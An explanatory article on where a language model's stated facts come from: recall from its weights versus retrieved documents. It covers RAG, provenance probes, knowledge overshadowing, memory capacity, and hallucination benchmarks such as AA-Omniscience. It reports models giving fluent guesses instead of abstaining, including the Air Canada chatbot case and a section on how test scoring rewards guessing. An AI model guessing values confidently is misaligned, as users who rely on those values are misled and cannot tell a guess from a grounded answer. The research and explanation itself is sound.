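# Answers from a language model's memory and answers from sources: why fluent text hides values that rest on nothing

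## Where a language model's answer can come from

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until the model predicts well what comes next in a passage. When someone asks a chat assistant built on such a model for a fact, the answer can come from the weights, which hold a compressed blend of the training text, or from a document that the assistant's software fetched and gave to the model with the question. Both kinds of answer are written in the same fluent prose, so someone who reads "the default is 100" cannot tell from those words whether the number came from a manual, came from the weights, or has no basis.

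### One step for every word

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard formulation, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, set out, a model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

P(text) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

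The software writes by working through this product one factor at a time. The network condenses the question, any documents and the answer so far into a list of numbers. It uses that list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the answer and repeats the process.

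A language model uses the same step to copy a value, recall one or guess one. If a manual in the input gives the number for a setting, the number's tokens score highly because they appear in the input. If there is no manual but the training text often paired the setting with that number, the tokens score highly because of the model's weights. If neither is true, softmax still assigns a probability to every token, one token still scores highest, and the software prints it. Unlike a database query, this step cannot return an empty result. The model can write "I do not know", but only if those tokens outscore the alternatives.

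Petroni and colleagues published lists that show this for BERT, a 2018 model that fills in a blank instead of continuing a text but whose last step is the same softmax. For "iPod Touch is produced by", the larger version of BERT ranked Apple first with a probability of about 20 percent, just ahead of Nokia at 18 percent. For "JDK is developed by" (the JDK is the toolkit for the Java programming language), it ranked IBM first at about 14 percent, followed by Intel and Microsoft. The right answer, Oracle, was not in the top five. Someone who saw only the top answer to each would see two plausible company names. Petroni and colleagues noticed that BERT's wrong answers were generally of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace or a company for a product, which is a good part of why wrong answers are hard to spot.

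When BERT gave its first choice a high probability, the choice was more often right. But the printed sentence doesn't show that probability, which measures how likely a word was and not where it came from. A value copied from a page and a value repeated ten thousand times in training can both have a probability close to 1.

### From knowledge in the weights to search

The blanks in those examples come from LAMA, a test that Petroni and colleagues built to find out whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a database of facts such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap in a sentence expressing it. Across some 34,000 facts from Wikidata, the large version of BERT ranked the right word first 32.3 percent of the time. It did so for 74.5 percent of facts about one-to-one relations, such as a country's capital, and 24.3 percent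 where both sides of the relation can have several partners. On a separate set of birth dates, it ranked the right answer first 1.4 percent of the time.

A language model's *parametric memory* is what it can state from its weights, or parameters, alone, without a document in front of it. The word "memory" slightly overstates its precision. According to the survey *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the weights encode knowledge as probability distributions, not as precise factual records, and they stop changing when training ends. Where the training texts disagreed, the resulting distribution may not favour the correct value.

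Even a right answer is weak evidence of a stored fact. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might only have learned which names tend to occur together. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reviews later tests that support this concern. BERT's accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt, and it could reach some answers through shallow cues in the wording. In one published LAMA example, BERT was asked where Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born and ranked Rome and Florence equally, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. Florence is correct, but BERT could have produced the whole list from the Italian-sounding name, without any knowledge of the man.

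*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) tested models of up to about 11 billion parameters on ordinary questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences. The models received only the question, a task the paper named closed-book question answering. *Closed-book* has since become the general word for answering without documents, search or other tools.

The alternative is to give the model something to read. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of a hundred words and built a searchable index of them. Their system turned each question into a vector, found the passages whose vectors matched it best, and joined each passage to the question before a text generator wrote the answer. In one of their two versions the probability of each next token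 is a weighted average over the passages:

P(next token) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(next token | question, passage, answer so far)

The design's name, *retrieval-augmented generation* or RAG, now refers to any system that searches a collection and gives the model the passages it finds before the model answers. A *retrieved source* is text that reaches the model's input in this way. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, the 11-billion-parameter closed-book model matched the reference answer 34.5 percent of the time. The original RAG system scored 44.5 percent with a 400-million-parameter generator.

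Lewis and colleagues also showed how much the answer depends on the source. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. When the document index and the office-holders were from the same year, the system named the right person in about 70 percent of cases. Accuracy fell to 12 percent for the 2016 office-holders with the 2018 index, and to 4 percent for the 2018 office-holders with the 2016 index. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the difference in answers came from the documents.

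A model can still draw on its weights when it has a document, though. On questions where no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the system got 11.8 percent right, using its weights, hints in the passages, or both. A quiz clue it wrote about Hemingway shows how the two sources can mix. The clue named two novels, *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*, and Lewis and colleagues tracked how heavily the system relied on each passage at each token. One passage dominated at the word "Sun" and another at the start of the second title. After the first token of each title, the system relied on the passages more evenly, as if no particular one mattered any more. When they gave the generator only the opening "The Sun", without any documents, it completed the title. Retrieval had started the title and parametric memory could finish it, but a reader can't tell from the clue where each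 part came from.

Liang and colleagues describe RAG as the prevailing way to give a model outside knowledge. The 2020 system ran retrieval for every question. In later designs, which *Rationale-Augmented Retrieval with Constrained LLM Re-Ranking for Task Discovery* (2025) lists among the extensions of RAG, the model chooses while writing whether to search. Such an assistant may answer one question from its weights and search for the next in the same conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, therefore recommend testing a model in three separate settings: weights only, a fixed offline collection, and live search. Otherwise a score mixes what the model can recall with what it was able to look up. An assistant may display a notice that a search ran, but the notice does not mark which words of the answer came from the results.

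### The default number of trees

The running example below is the default value of a setting in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library for Python. One of the library's tools is the random forest, which fits many decision trees to different samples of the data and averages their predictions. The setting `n_estimators` determines how many trees the forest has, and a programmer who does not set it gets the default.

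Scikit-learn's current reference page, *RandomForestClassifier*, gives the default as 100 and adds that it changed from 10 in release 0.22. The developers had announced this change well ahead, in the September 2018 notes for release 0.20.0, which are part of scikit-learn's *Version 0.20.4* (2019). The notes also state that until 0.22 the library will print a warning whenever a program relies on the default.

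A user wrote to the mailing list, puzzled that a random forest's predicted probabilities had only one decimal place. The developer Mueller (2017), in *Random forest prediction probability value is limited to a single decimal point*, replied that the default of ten trees was "too small for basically all applications". If the trees grow without limits, each gives its full vote to one class, so the average of ten votes can only change in steps of a tenth.

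Suppose someone asks an assistant for the default, and the assistant replies, "The default value of `n_estimators` in `RandomForestClassifier` is 100." The assistant could have produced that answer in at least three ways.

It may have searched, found the reference page and copied the number. The tokens "100" were in the input.

The model may have answered closed-book, without looking anything up. In that case, its training text contained enough documentation, tutorials and forum posts from after the change for "100" to score higher than "10". The answer is then a summary of what people had written by the time training stopped, weighted by how often they wrote it.

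Or the weights may hold nothing useful about this setting. The sentence still needs a whole number, and 100 is the sort of round figure often used as a software default. The model then produces 100 because it is the right type of answer, as IBM was for the JDK, though this time the answer happens to be true.

The reply is identical in all three cases, but changing the question can make the replies differ. Someone still running release 0.20 needs the answer 10, which an assistant can supply if it fetches the notes for that release. An assistant working from memory may well still answer 100, because most recent text about the library contains that number. A guess has no connection to any release. A programmer who believes the answer is 100 ends up with a forest of ten trees and probabilities in tenths.

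### Correct, grounded, and where it came from

A *grounded value* is a number, name or setting supported by a source the model has available when it answers. A grounded value isn't necessarily correct, because correctness depends on the world rather than on the source. When Zhang and colleagues evaluate systems that retrieve, they score whether an answer is correct separately from whether the retrieved passage supports it. All four combinations occur. Each cell of this table uses the same question, which asks for the default number of trees in the current release.

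| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The assistant fetches the current reference page and answers "100". | The search returns a record made for release 0.20.1, and the assistant answers "10". |
| **Not grounded** | With no document, the assistant answers "100". | With no document, the assistant answers "10", as older tutorials did. |

An answer can be grounded in an accurate source and still be wrong. OpenML, a site for sharing machine-learning experiments, still hosts the 2018 record *sklearn.ensemble.forest.RandomForestClassifier*, which lists a default of 10. That value is accurate for the release the record describes, so anyone who checked an answer of 10 against the page would find it supported, even if the question was about a release with a different default.

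Ungrounded errors can cost money, as when Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's misinformation about bereavement fares. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) discuss this case in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* and argue that the airline could have checked the answer against its official policy if it had been able to see where the answer came from.

*Provenance* means where a stated value came from, whether or not it is correct. Knowing that an answer is grounded is not enough to establish its provenance. If the reference page is in the input and the weights also favour 100, the answer is grounded whether the model took the value from the page or from its weights. A citation attached to the answer does not show which it used either. Lewis and colleagues listed provenance among the open problems of language models in 2020, and the difficulty is mostly in tracing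 values that come from the weights. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to store knowledge and rates external stores strongest for provenance and parametric memory weakest for auditing.

### Traces inside the network

A network's internal state holds some trace of where an answer came from, although the finished text does not record it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The models answered "Paris" both when the document stated it and when the document was about snow. When then asked for the source of the answer, they typically replied "context" in the first case and "knowledge" in the second.

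Afendulev and colleagues then asked what the reply depends on. While a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to process later tokens. Deleting the document's stored results after the model had answered changed none of the replies. The researchers then took the stored results for the question and answer from a run with a supporting document and copied them into a run with an irrelevant one. In every usable case, on all four models, the reply switched to "context". The question and answer had the same wording in both runs, so the switch must have come from the stored results. It is less clear whether those results encode the presence of supporting evidence, the model's use of it, or both.

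Brink and colleagues detect such traces with small, separate classifiers that take the network's internal activations as input. They removed a name from a Wikipedia passage if earlier tests had shown that the model could recall it, and left the name in if the model could not, so that each answer had only one possible origin. The best classifier distinguished recalled answers from those taken from the passage with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the method requires access to their internals. A chat user can only ask the assistant where its answer came from, and Afendulev and colleagues do not establish how reliable the reply is outside their controlled task.

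## How common facts crowd out rare ones in training

People who work with language models often call the weights a lossy average of the training text. *Average* means that when a question fits several kinds of training text equally well, the probabilities the model predicts are a weighted average of those each kind would predict. *Lossy* means that nobody could rebuild the training text from the weights, because training merges many of the details that distinguished one text from another and never stores others. Either the averaging or the loss can produce a wrong default value.

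### Why the probabilities follow the shares

The training loss at each position in a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that comes next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.7 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

Now take all the positions in the training data where the preceding text is the same. Token i comes next in a share qᵢ of them. The model has the same input each time, so it has to give the same probabilities pᵢ each time, and its average loss is

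L = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ + Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on the model's weights. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every pᵢ equals qᵢ. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the same identity and adds that the probabilities are a good guide to whether an answer is right only if the training text is representative of the task.

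In the running example, scikit-learn raised the default number of trees from 10 to 100 in release 0.22. Suppose that 60 percent of the training texts that state the default say 10 and 40 percent say 100. These shares are invented, as are all the scikit-learn probabilities in this section. Suppose also that each number is a single token and that the question does not mention a release. If p is the probability of 10, the loss is

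L(p) = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest where 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6 and a loss of 0.67. A model that put 90 percent on the majority answer would have an average loss of 0.98, because its loss would be 2.3 on each text where the answer is 100.

Written out by release, the prediction is a mixture:

P(value | question) = Σ P(release | question) × P(value | question, release)

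Every text in the mixture may be correct about the release it describes. A larger model would give the same 60–40 split, because the question doesn't specify a release.

The answer depends on how the software picks a token. If it always takes the most likely one, the answer is 10 every time, and the texts that say 100 have no effect. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, 100 appears in 40 percent of answers. Lowering the temperature, a setting that sharpens the probabilities before sampling, to 0.5 reduces that to 31 percent. The weighted mean, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46, never appears. Training averages the probabilities, not the values, so the answer is always a real default from some release, with no sign that the texts disagreed.

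Chat assistants may stray from these shares because developers train them further to follow instructions. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested models on prompts that implied how likely each option should be, and found that the models put too much probability on one option. Instruction-tuned versions had only 42 to 55 percent of the entropy of a calibrated answer. A 60–40 split that loses half its entropy becomes roughly 90–10. Someone who asked the same question five times would get the same number every time in about 59 percent of cases at 90–10, compared with 9 percent at 60–40. Repeating the question is therefore a poor way to find out that the training texts disagreed.

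### What a release number in the question changes

Adding "in release 0.22" to the question can narrow the mixture. If the training texts about that release are recognisable and all give the value as 100, the loss is lowest when the model assigns 100 a probability of 1, whatever the other texts contain.

Sometimes changing the version number in a question does not change the model's answer. This is harmless if the default was the same in every release, but it is a problem if the training texts do not say which release they describe. If a tutorial says "the default is 10" without a version number, the model cannot learn from it which release the 10 belongs to. If people also copy old tutorials into pages about newer releases, texts about the same release will disagree.

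A model can still give the more common value when both the training texts and the question name the release. This would not happen at the lowest possible loss, but a network doesn't store separate answer frequencies for each question. It computes all its predictions from the same weights, so what it learns from one wording carries over to similar wordings. This lets it answer questions that appear nowhere in its training text, but it also lets a frequent fact displace a rarer one that shares most of its wording, which is called *knowledge overshadowing*.

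### Knowledge overshadowing

The term comes from *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that wrote the survey of model memory in the previous section. A hallucination is fluent output that is false, and an amalgamated one combines parts of several true statements. The team looked for cases in OLMo-7B because its training corpus, Dolma, is public, which let them count how often each combination occurs. When asked for outstanding male nurses, OLMo included a woman; Dolma had 112,177 mentions of female nurses and 5,124 of male nurses. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Einstein.

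When asked for female AI scientists, the model listed Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. This example is weaker because the count was 431 to 0, so by that count there was no rarer knowledge to displace. All of these prompts were selected, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

To measure it, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. Each set of statements has a common group and a rare group. All statements in a set share most of their tokens, and a short distinguishing part determines the answer. One of their English examples shows the pattern: five different events all have the answer "Dubai", and a sixth has the answer "Istanbul". They varied three quantities, one at a time:

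| Quantity | Definition | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Relative popularity, P | Number of common statements divided by number of rare ones | 2 to 100 |
| Relative length, L | Shared plus distinguishing tokens, divided by distinguishing tokens | 1 to 100 |
| Model size, S | Number of parameters | 160 million to 13 billion |

When P or L was not the quantity under test, they held it at 5. The outcome is the relative hallucination rate:

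R = P(common answer | rare question) / P(common answer | common question)

The denominator corrects for models that have not learned even the common answer. If a model gives the common answer to 90 percent of common questions and to 45 percent of rare ones, R is 0.5.

The training statements never contradict each other. Unlike in the 60–40 mixture, the question always contains what the model needs, so a model at the lowest possible loss would make no errors. Zhang and colleagues describe the prediction as collapsing onto the shared wording, as if the distinguishing part of the question were missing. The model then predicts from the mixture of answers across the whole set, where the common answer's share is 5/6 when P is 5 and 100/101 when P is 100.

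The loss formula may explain why popularity matters so much. A model that has learned only the shared wording has an average loss on the answers of 0.64 when P is 2 and 0.06 when P is 100. Learning the exception can lower the loss by at most this amount, so the pressure to learn it is about eleven times weaker when P is 100.

Zhang and colleagues found that R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

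R(P) = α log(P/P_c),  R(L) = β log(L/L_c),  R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The Greek letters and the values with subscripts are constants fitted to the data. In a law of this form, each doubling of P adds the same amount to R. In the 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on invented events and asked it where each took place. The relative hallucination rate was 51 percent at a popularity ratio of 10, 59 percent at 25, 68 percent at 50 and 74 percent at 100. The rate cannot keep rising this way, because it has a ceiling near 100 percent, which it had already reached in some of the artificial data.

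Zhang and colleagues then used the lines fitted to random tokens to predict R for models fine-tuned on English sentences about times, places, gender, negation, arithmetic and logic. The average relative error was 8.0 percent, so a prediction for a true rate of 50 percent would typically be about four points off. This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on meaningless tokens. The method cannot yet predict errors about the real world, because the English data also came in sets with a known ratio, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot accurately count how popular a fact is in a large natural corpus.

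The researchers could vary only the wording for commercial models, whose training data is secret. When the question was short, GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0 percent chance of being alive. When a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50 percent, the familiar answer for a cat that starts out alive. When asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model gave the name Bengio, who is Canadian. These are single examples, but the cat example fits the law for L, because the word "dead" lost its effect as the shared text grew.

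A question about a software release has the same structure. If the question has 20 tokens and 4 of them are the release number, L is 5. Old and new documentation share the library, function and parameter names and differ in a few digits. The section on programming libraries reports how often models get releases wrong in practice.

### Getting the rare answer back out

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, CoDA, which changes how the software picks tokens and needs no retraining. The software runs the question in full and again with one token masked, and compares the two sets of probabilities to find tokens whose influence has been lost. It then scores each plausible candidate for the answer by

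score = log P(candidate | full question) − log P(candidate | masked question)

Suppose the question is about release 0.22, and the model gives 10 a probability of 0.55 and 100 a probability of 0.45. With the release number masked, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. Ordinary decoding prints 10. The scores are −0.09 for 10 and +0.12 for 100, so CoDA prints 100, the answer that the release number made more likely. A cut-off removes candidates with less than 1 percent of the top candidate's probability, so that an absurd answer cannot win through a tiny increase in probability.

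On artificial statements, CoDA raised the share of exactly correct answers from 21.6 to 49.5 percent for Mistral-7B. For Llama-2-7B, it raised the share from 28.8 to 41.9 percent on proverbs that the model had to finish with an unusual word, and from 8.5 to 26.8 percent on questions with an altered document. These are the largest gains on each benchmark, but most answers were still wrong. CoDA helped less as P and L grew, and it slightly lowered Llama's score on two of five general tests. Because the method adds no information, the weights must have already held some trace of every artificial statement it recovered, with the rare answer scored below the common one.

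### How much a parameter can hold

Some details are absent, though, because the weights have a limited capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity with biographies of invented people. Each attribute has a known number of possible values, so it is easy to compute how many bits are needed to store it. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes 16 bits, and one of 300 universities takes about 8. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes and calculated how many bits each model must have stored to answer as accurately as it did.

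"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" reports that language models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters stores 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

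Estimates of bits stored per parameter vary with the set-up. Morris and colleagues, in *How much can language models memorize?*, estimated 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Their data had no general pattern to learn, so any improvement had to come from memorising. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their approach with random labels and got 0.78 bits per parameter for its own family of small models. That figure is the slope of a line through the largest amounts the models stored, which the paper does not present as upper limits.

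Even at the highest of these estimates, a model can't store a verbatim copy of its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. Dolma has three trillion tokens, which leaves less than a hundredth of a bit for each. The model therefore loses most of the exact wording and much of the record of which page said what.

We cannot tell from the estimates which facts a model has lost, or whether a particular error came from a lack of room. Storing whether a value is 10 or 100 takes at most one bit, so whether a model keeps such a detail probably depends more on how often it appears in training and what surrounds it. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. The model's capacity for the useful material fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but by a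 factor of only 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times.

Adding a special token to the start of every useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold. The token worked much like a web domain at the top of a page, and the models learned without instruction that text marked with it was worth storing. A release number at the top of every manual page might help in a similar way, but this is a guess, because the token separated useful text from junk, whereas a release number would have to separate one useful text from another.

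In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested whether models can recall the facts encoded in their weights. They gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact, and counted the fact as encoded if the model could supply it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed there. They then asked about the same fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them directly. The models did worse on rare facts mainly in recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of facts from little-read pages and 99.5 percent from popular ones, but it recalled 63 percent of the encoded facts from little-read pages, compared with 85 percent from popular ones. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so facts from a source such as an old release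 note may be missing from the weights more often.

### Do larger models overshadow more?

The third part of the law implies, surprisingly, that a larger model is more likely to give the common answer to a rare question. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that larger models compress more and so merge rare patterns into common ones. Their 2024 figures support this implication only loosely. Within the Pythia family of models, the average rate on artificial data was 77 percent at 160 million parameters, between 78 and 79 percent at the three middle sizes, and 82 percent at 2.8 billion. At a popularity ratio of 100, however, the smallest Pythia model had a higher rate than the largest. Phi-2, a different model of the same size as the largest Pythia, averaged 89 percent. These two models differ by more than the whole Pythia range, so comparing models from different families reveals little about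 the effect of size.

Overshadowing also depends on how long a model has trained. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, repeated the artificial set-up on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and measured overshadowing after every pass through the data. Larger models began to overshadow earlier, but did so for less time and recovered faster. At first the common statements dominated the loss. Once the model had learned them, the rare ones made up a growing share of the remaining loss, and training shifted towards them. Measuring only early in training would therefore suggest that size makes overshadowing worse, while measuring later could suggest the opposite. However, recovery took repeated passes over the same rare statements, and a rare fact on the web may not appear that often in training.

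Tests of real facts clearly show that larger models know more of them. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity to 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91 percent of the variation. Release date made no detectable difference once size was accounted for, so newer models know more rare facts mainly because they are larger.

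In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on the same text. Most performed about equally well on facts that appeared often in that text but differed notably on rarer ones.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the works existed. The real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion, so the larger model recalled less famous work. In the smallest Llama, one classic crowded out other work in political science. Eight of the model's nine references on that topic were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

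These tests do not directly refute the law, because they did not select questions about facts that have a similar but more popular counterpart. A model could know more rare facts overall and still confuse the most similar pairs. But if size made overshadowing much worse in general, large models should improve little on rare facts, yet that is where they improve most. Both kinds of experiment give solid support for the effect of popularity. The effect of size seems more specific to models of up to 13 billion parameters, on artificial data, at one stage of training.

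Making models larger has not closed the gap between common and rare topics, either. The largest model that Smith and colleagues tested, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works.

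## Why a model answers when it does not know

A model that lacks a fact can *abstain*, or say that it does not know, instead of making up an answer. Most tests of knowledge reveal little about abstention, because they count only right answers and score an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

### A test that subtracts wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, is a closed-book test that separates the two. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics combined. An automated agent wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, and trial runs on leading models helped keep them hard.

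The agent also revised the questions so that each has one short answer. "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" makes sense only to someone with the source page open, so the agent rewrote it to ask which JavaScript error type results from using the delete operator on super.prop. If the answer depends on a version number, the question includes it, so a missing version number cannot explain a wrong answer, as it could in the 60–40 example of the previous section.

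The models are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

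Jackson and colleagues compute three figures from the grades:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

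### From just above zero to 67

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, the score a program would get by abstaining from every question. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. It got 36 percent of the questions right, so it must have got about 31 percent wrong. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39 percent, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so it answered about 49 percent of all questions wrong and had a net score of about −10.

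Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16 percent of questions correctly, far fewer than GPT-5, but its hallucination rate was 26 percent. It gave about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 49 for GPT-5.

Gemini 3 Pro then raised the record to 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes the score mainly to accuracy, which was 14 points above Grok 4's. The figures support this. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 53 percent of the questions correctly, so a net score of 13 means it answered about 40 percent incorrectly, roughly as many as Grok 4. It therefore scored higher by giving more correct answers, without abstaining more often.

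Artificial Analysis has since revised the questions. Version 1.1 has 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new one, so easier questions cannot explain the rise since 2025. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent.

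### Why neither rate is enough

The two published figures for Fable are enough to work out the rest. Of every hundred questions it gets 79 right, and 79 − 67 = 12 wrong. It fails to get 21 right, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57 percent. (Both inputs are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 percent.)

Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4 percent, which sounds like a far more reliable model. The rankings also put a ceiling on its accuracy. Argon is not among the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so its own can be no higher than that. If a is its accuracy in percent, then

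a − 0.04 × (100 − a) ≤ 64

which gives an accuracy of at most about 65 percent. The table compares Fable with Argon at that ceiling.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon, at most 65% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 65 |
| Wrong | 12 | about 1 |
| Abstained or partially right | 9 | about 34 |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 2% |

Argon makes far fewer errors but leaves at least a third of the questions without a full answer. Someone who relied on Fable instead would get at least 14 more right answers per hundred questions and about 11 more wrong ones, and could not tell from the prose which were wrong.

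A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero, and the third-lowest rate on the list, 8 percent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The rate can also rise as a model improves. If Fable learned the answers to five questions on which it now abstains, it would still make 12 errors, but its rate would rise from 57 percent (12/21) to 75 percent (12/16). A similar effect may explain why Fable's rate is higher than the 48 percent that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported for Claude 4.1 Opus, which gave more than twice as many wrong answers per hundred questions.

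Accuracy alone has the opposite fault, because it ignores wrong answers. The net score combines the two, but it assumes that one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which may suit a quiz better than a production server.

### Guesses that come from error-free text

Models tend to guess partly because of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave dates in July, June and January, but the correct date is in autumn.

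Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text, so it learns to answer a question about a birthday with a date. If it has not learned the person's birthday, its probabilities spread over the calendar, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on these errors for facts that follow no pattern, so that nobody could work out one from the others. In their theorem, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

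error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. It is usually small after pretraining.

If a fifth of the training examples about birthdays are one-offs, there are 100 million examples, and δ is zero, the lower limit on the error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so the model will get at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.12 and the limit drops to about 8 percent, so the theorem gives a higher limit for larger collections.

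Alan Turing showed that the share of observations that have occurred only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. So if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others do not appear at all, and the model cannot know those.

The theorem assumes that every training example is true, so removing false statements from the training data would not eliminate these errors. But the theorem does not show that every system must make them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, although it would be very bad at predicting text. Developers also train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors, yet the models still guess often.

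### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of tests. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − c(1 − p)

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, when

p > c/(1 + c)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. A randomly guessed birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. A penalty of 1, as in the net score, raises the threshold to 50 percent, a penalty of 3 raises it to 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 percent.

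If a model has a 60 percent chance of being right about the default number of trees in a random forest, and a right answer earns 1 point, then answering earns 0.6 points on average when wrong answers carry no penalty. The average falls to 0.2 with a penalty of 1 point and to −0.6 with a penalty of 3. The best policy is therefore to answer in the first two cases and abstain in the third, although the model's knowledge is the same in all three.

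The penalty can also reverse a ranking. If Fable answered as it does now, a penalty of 3 would lower its score from 67 to 79 − 36 = 43. Argon would then overtake it as long as Argon's accuracy is above about 49 percent.

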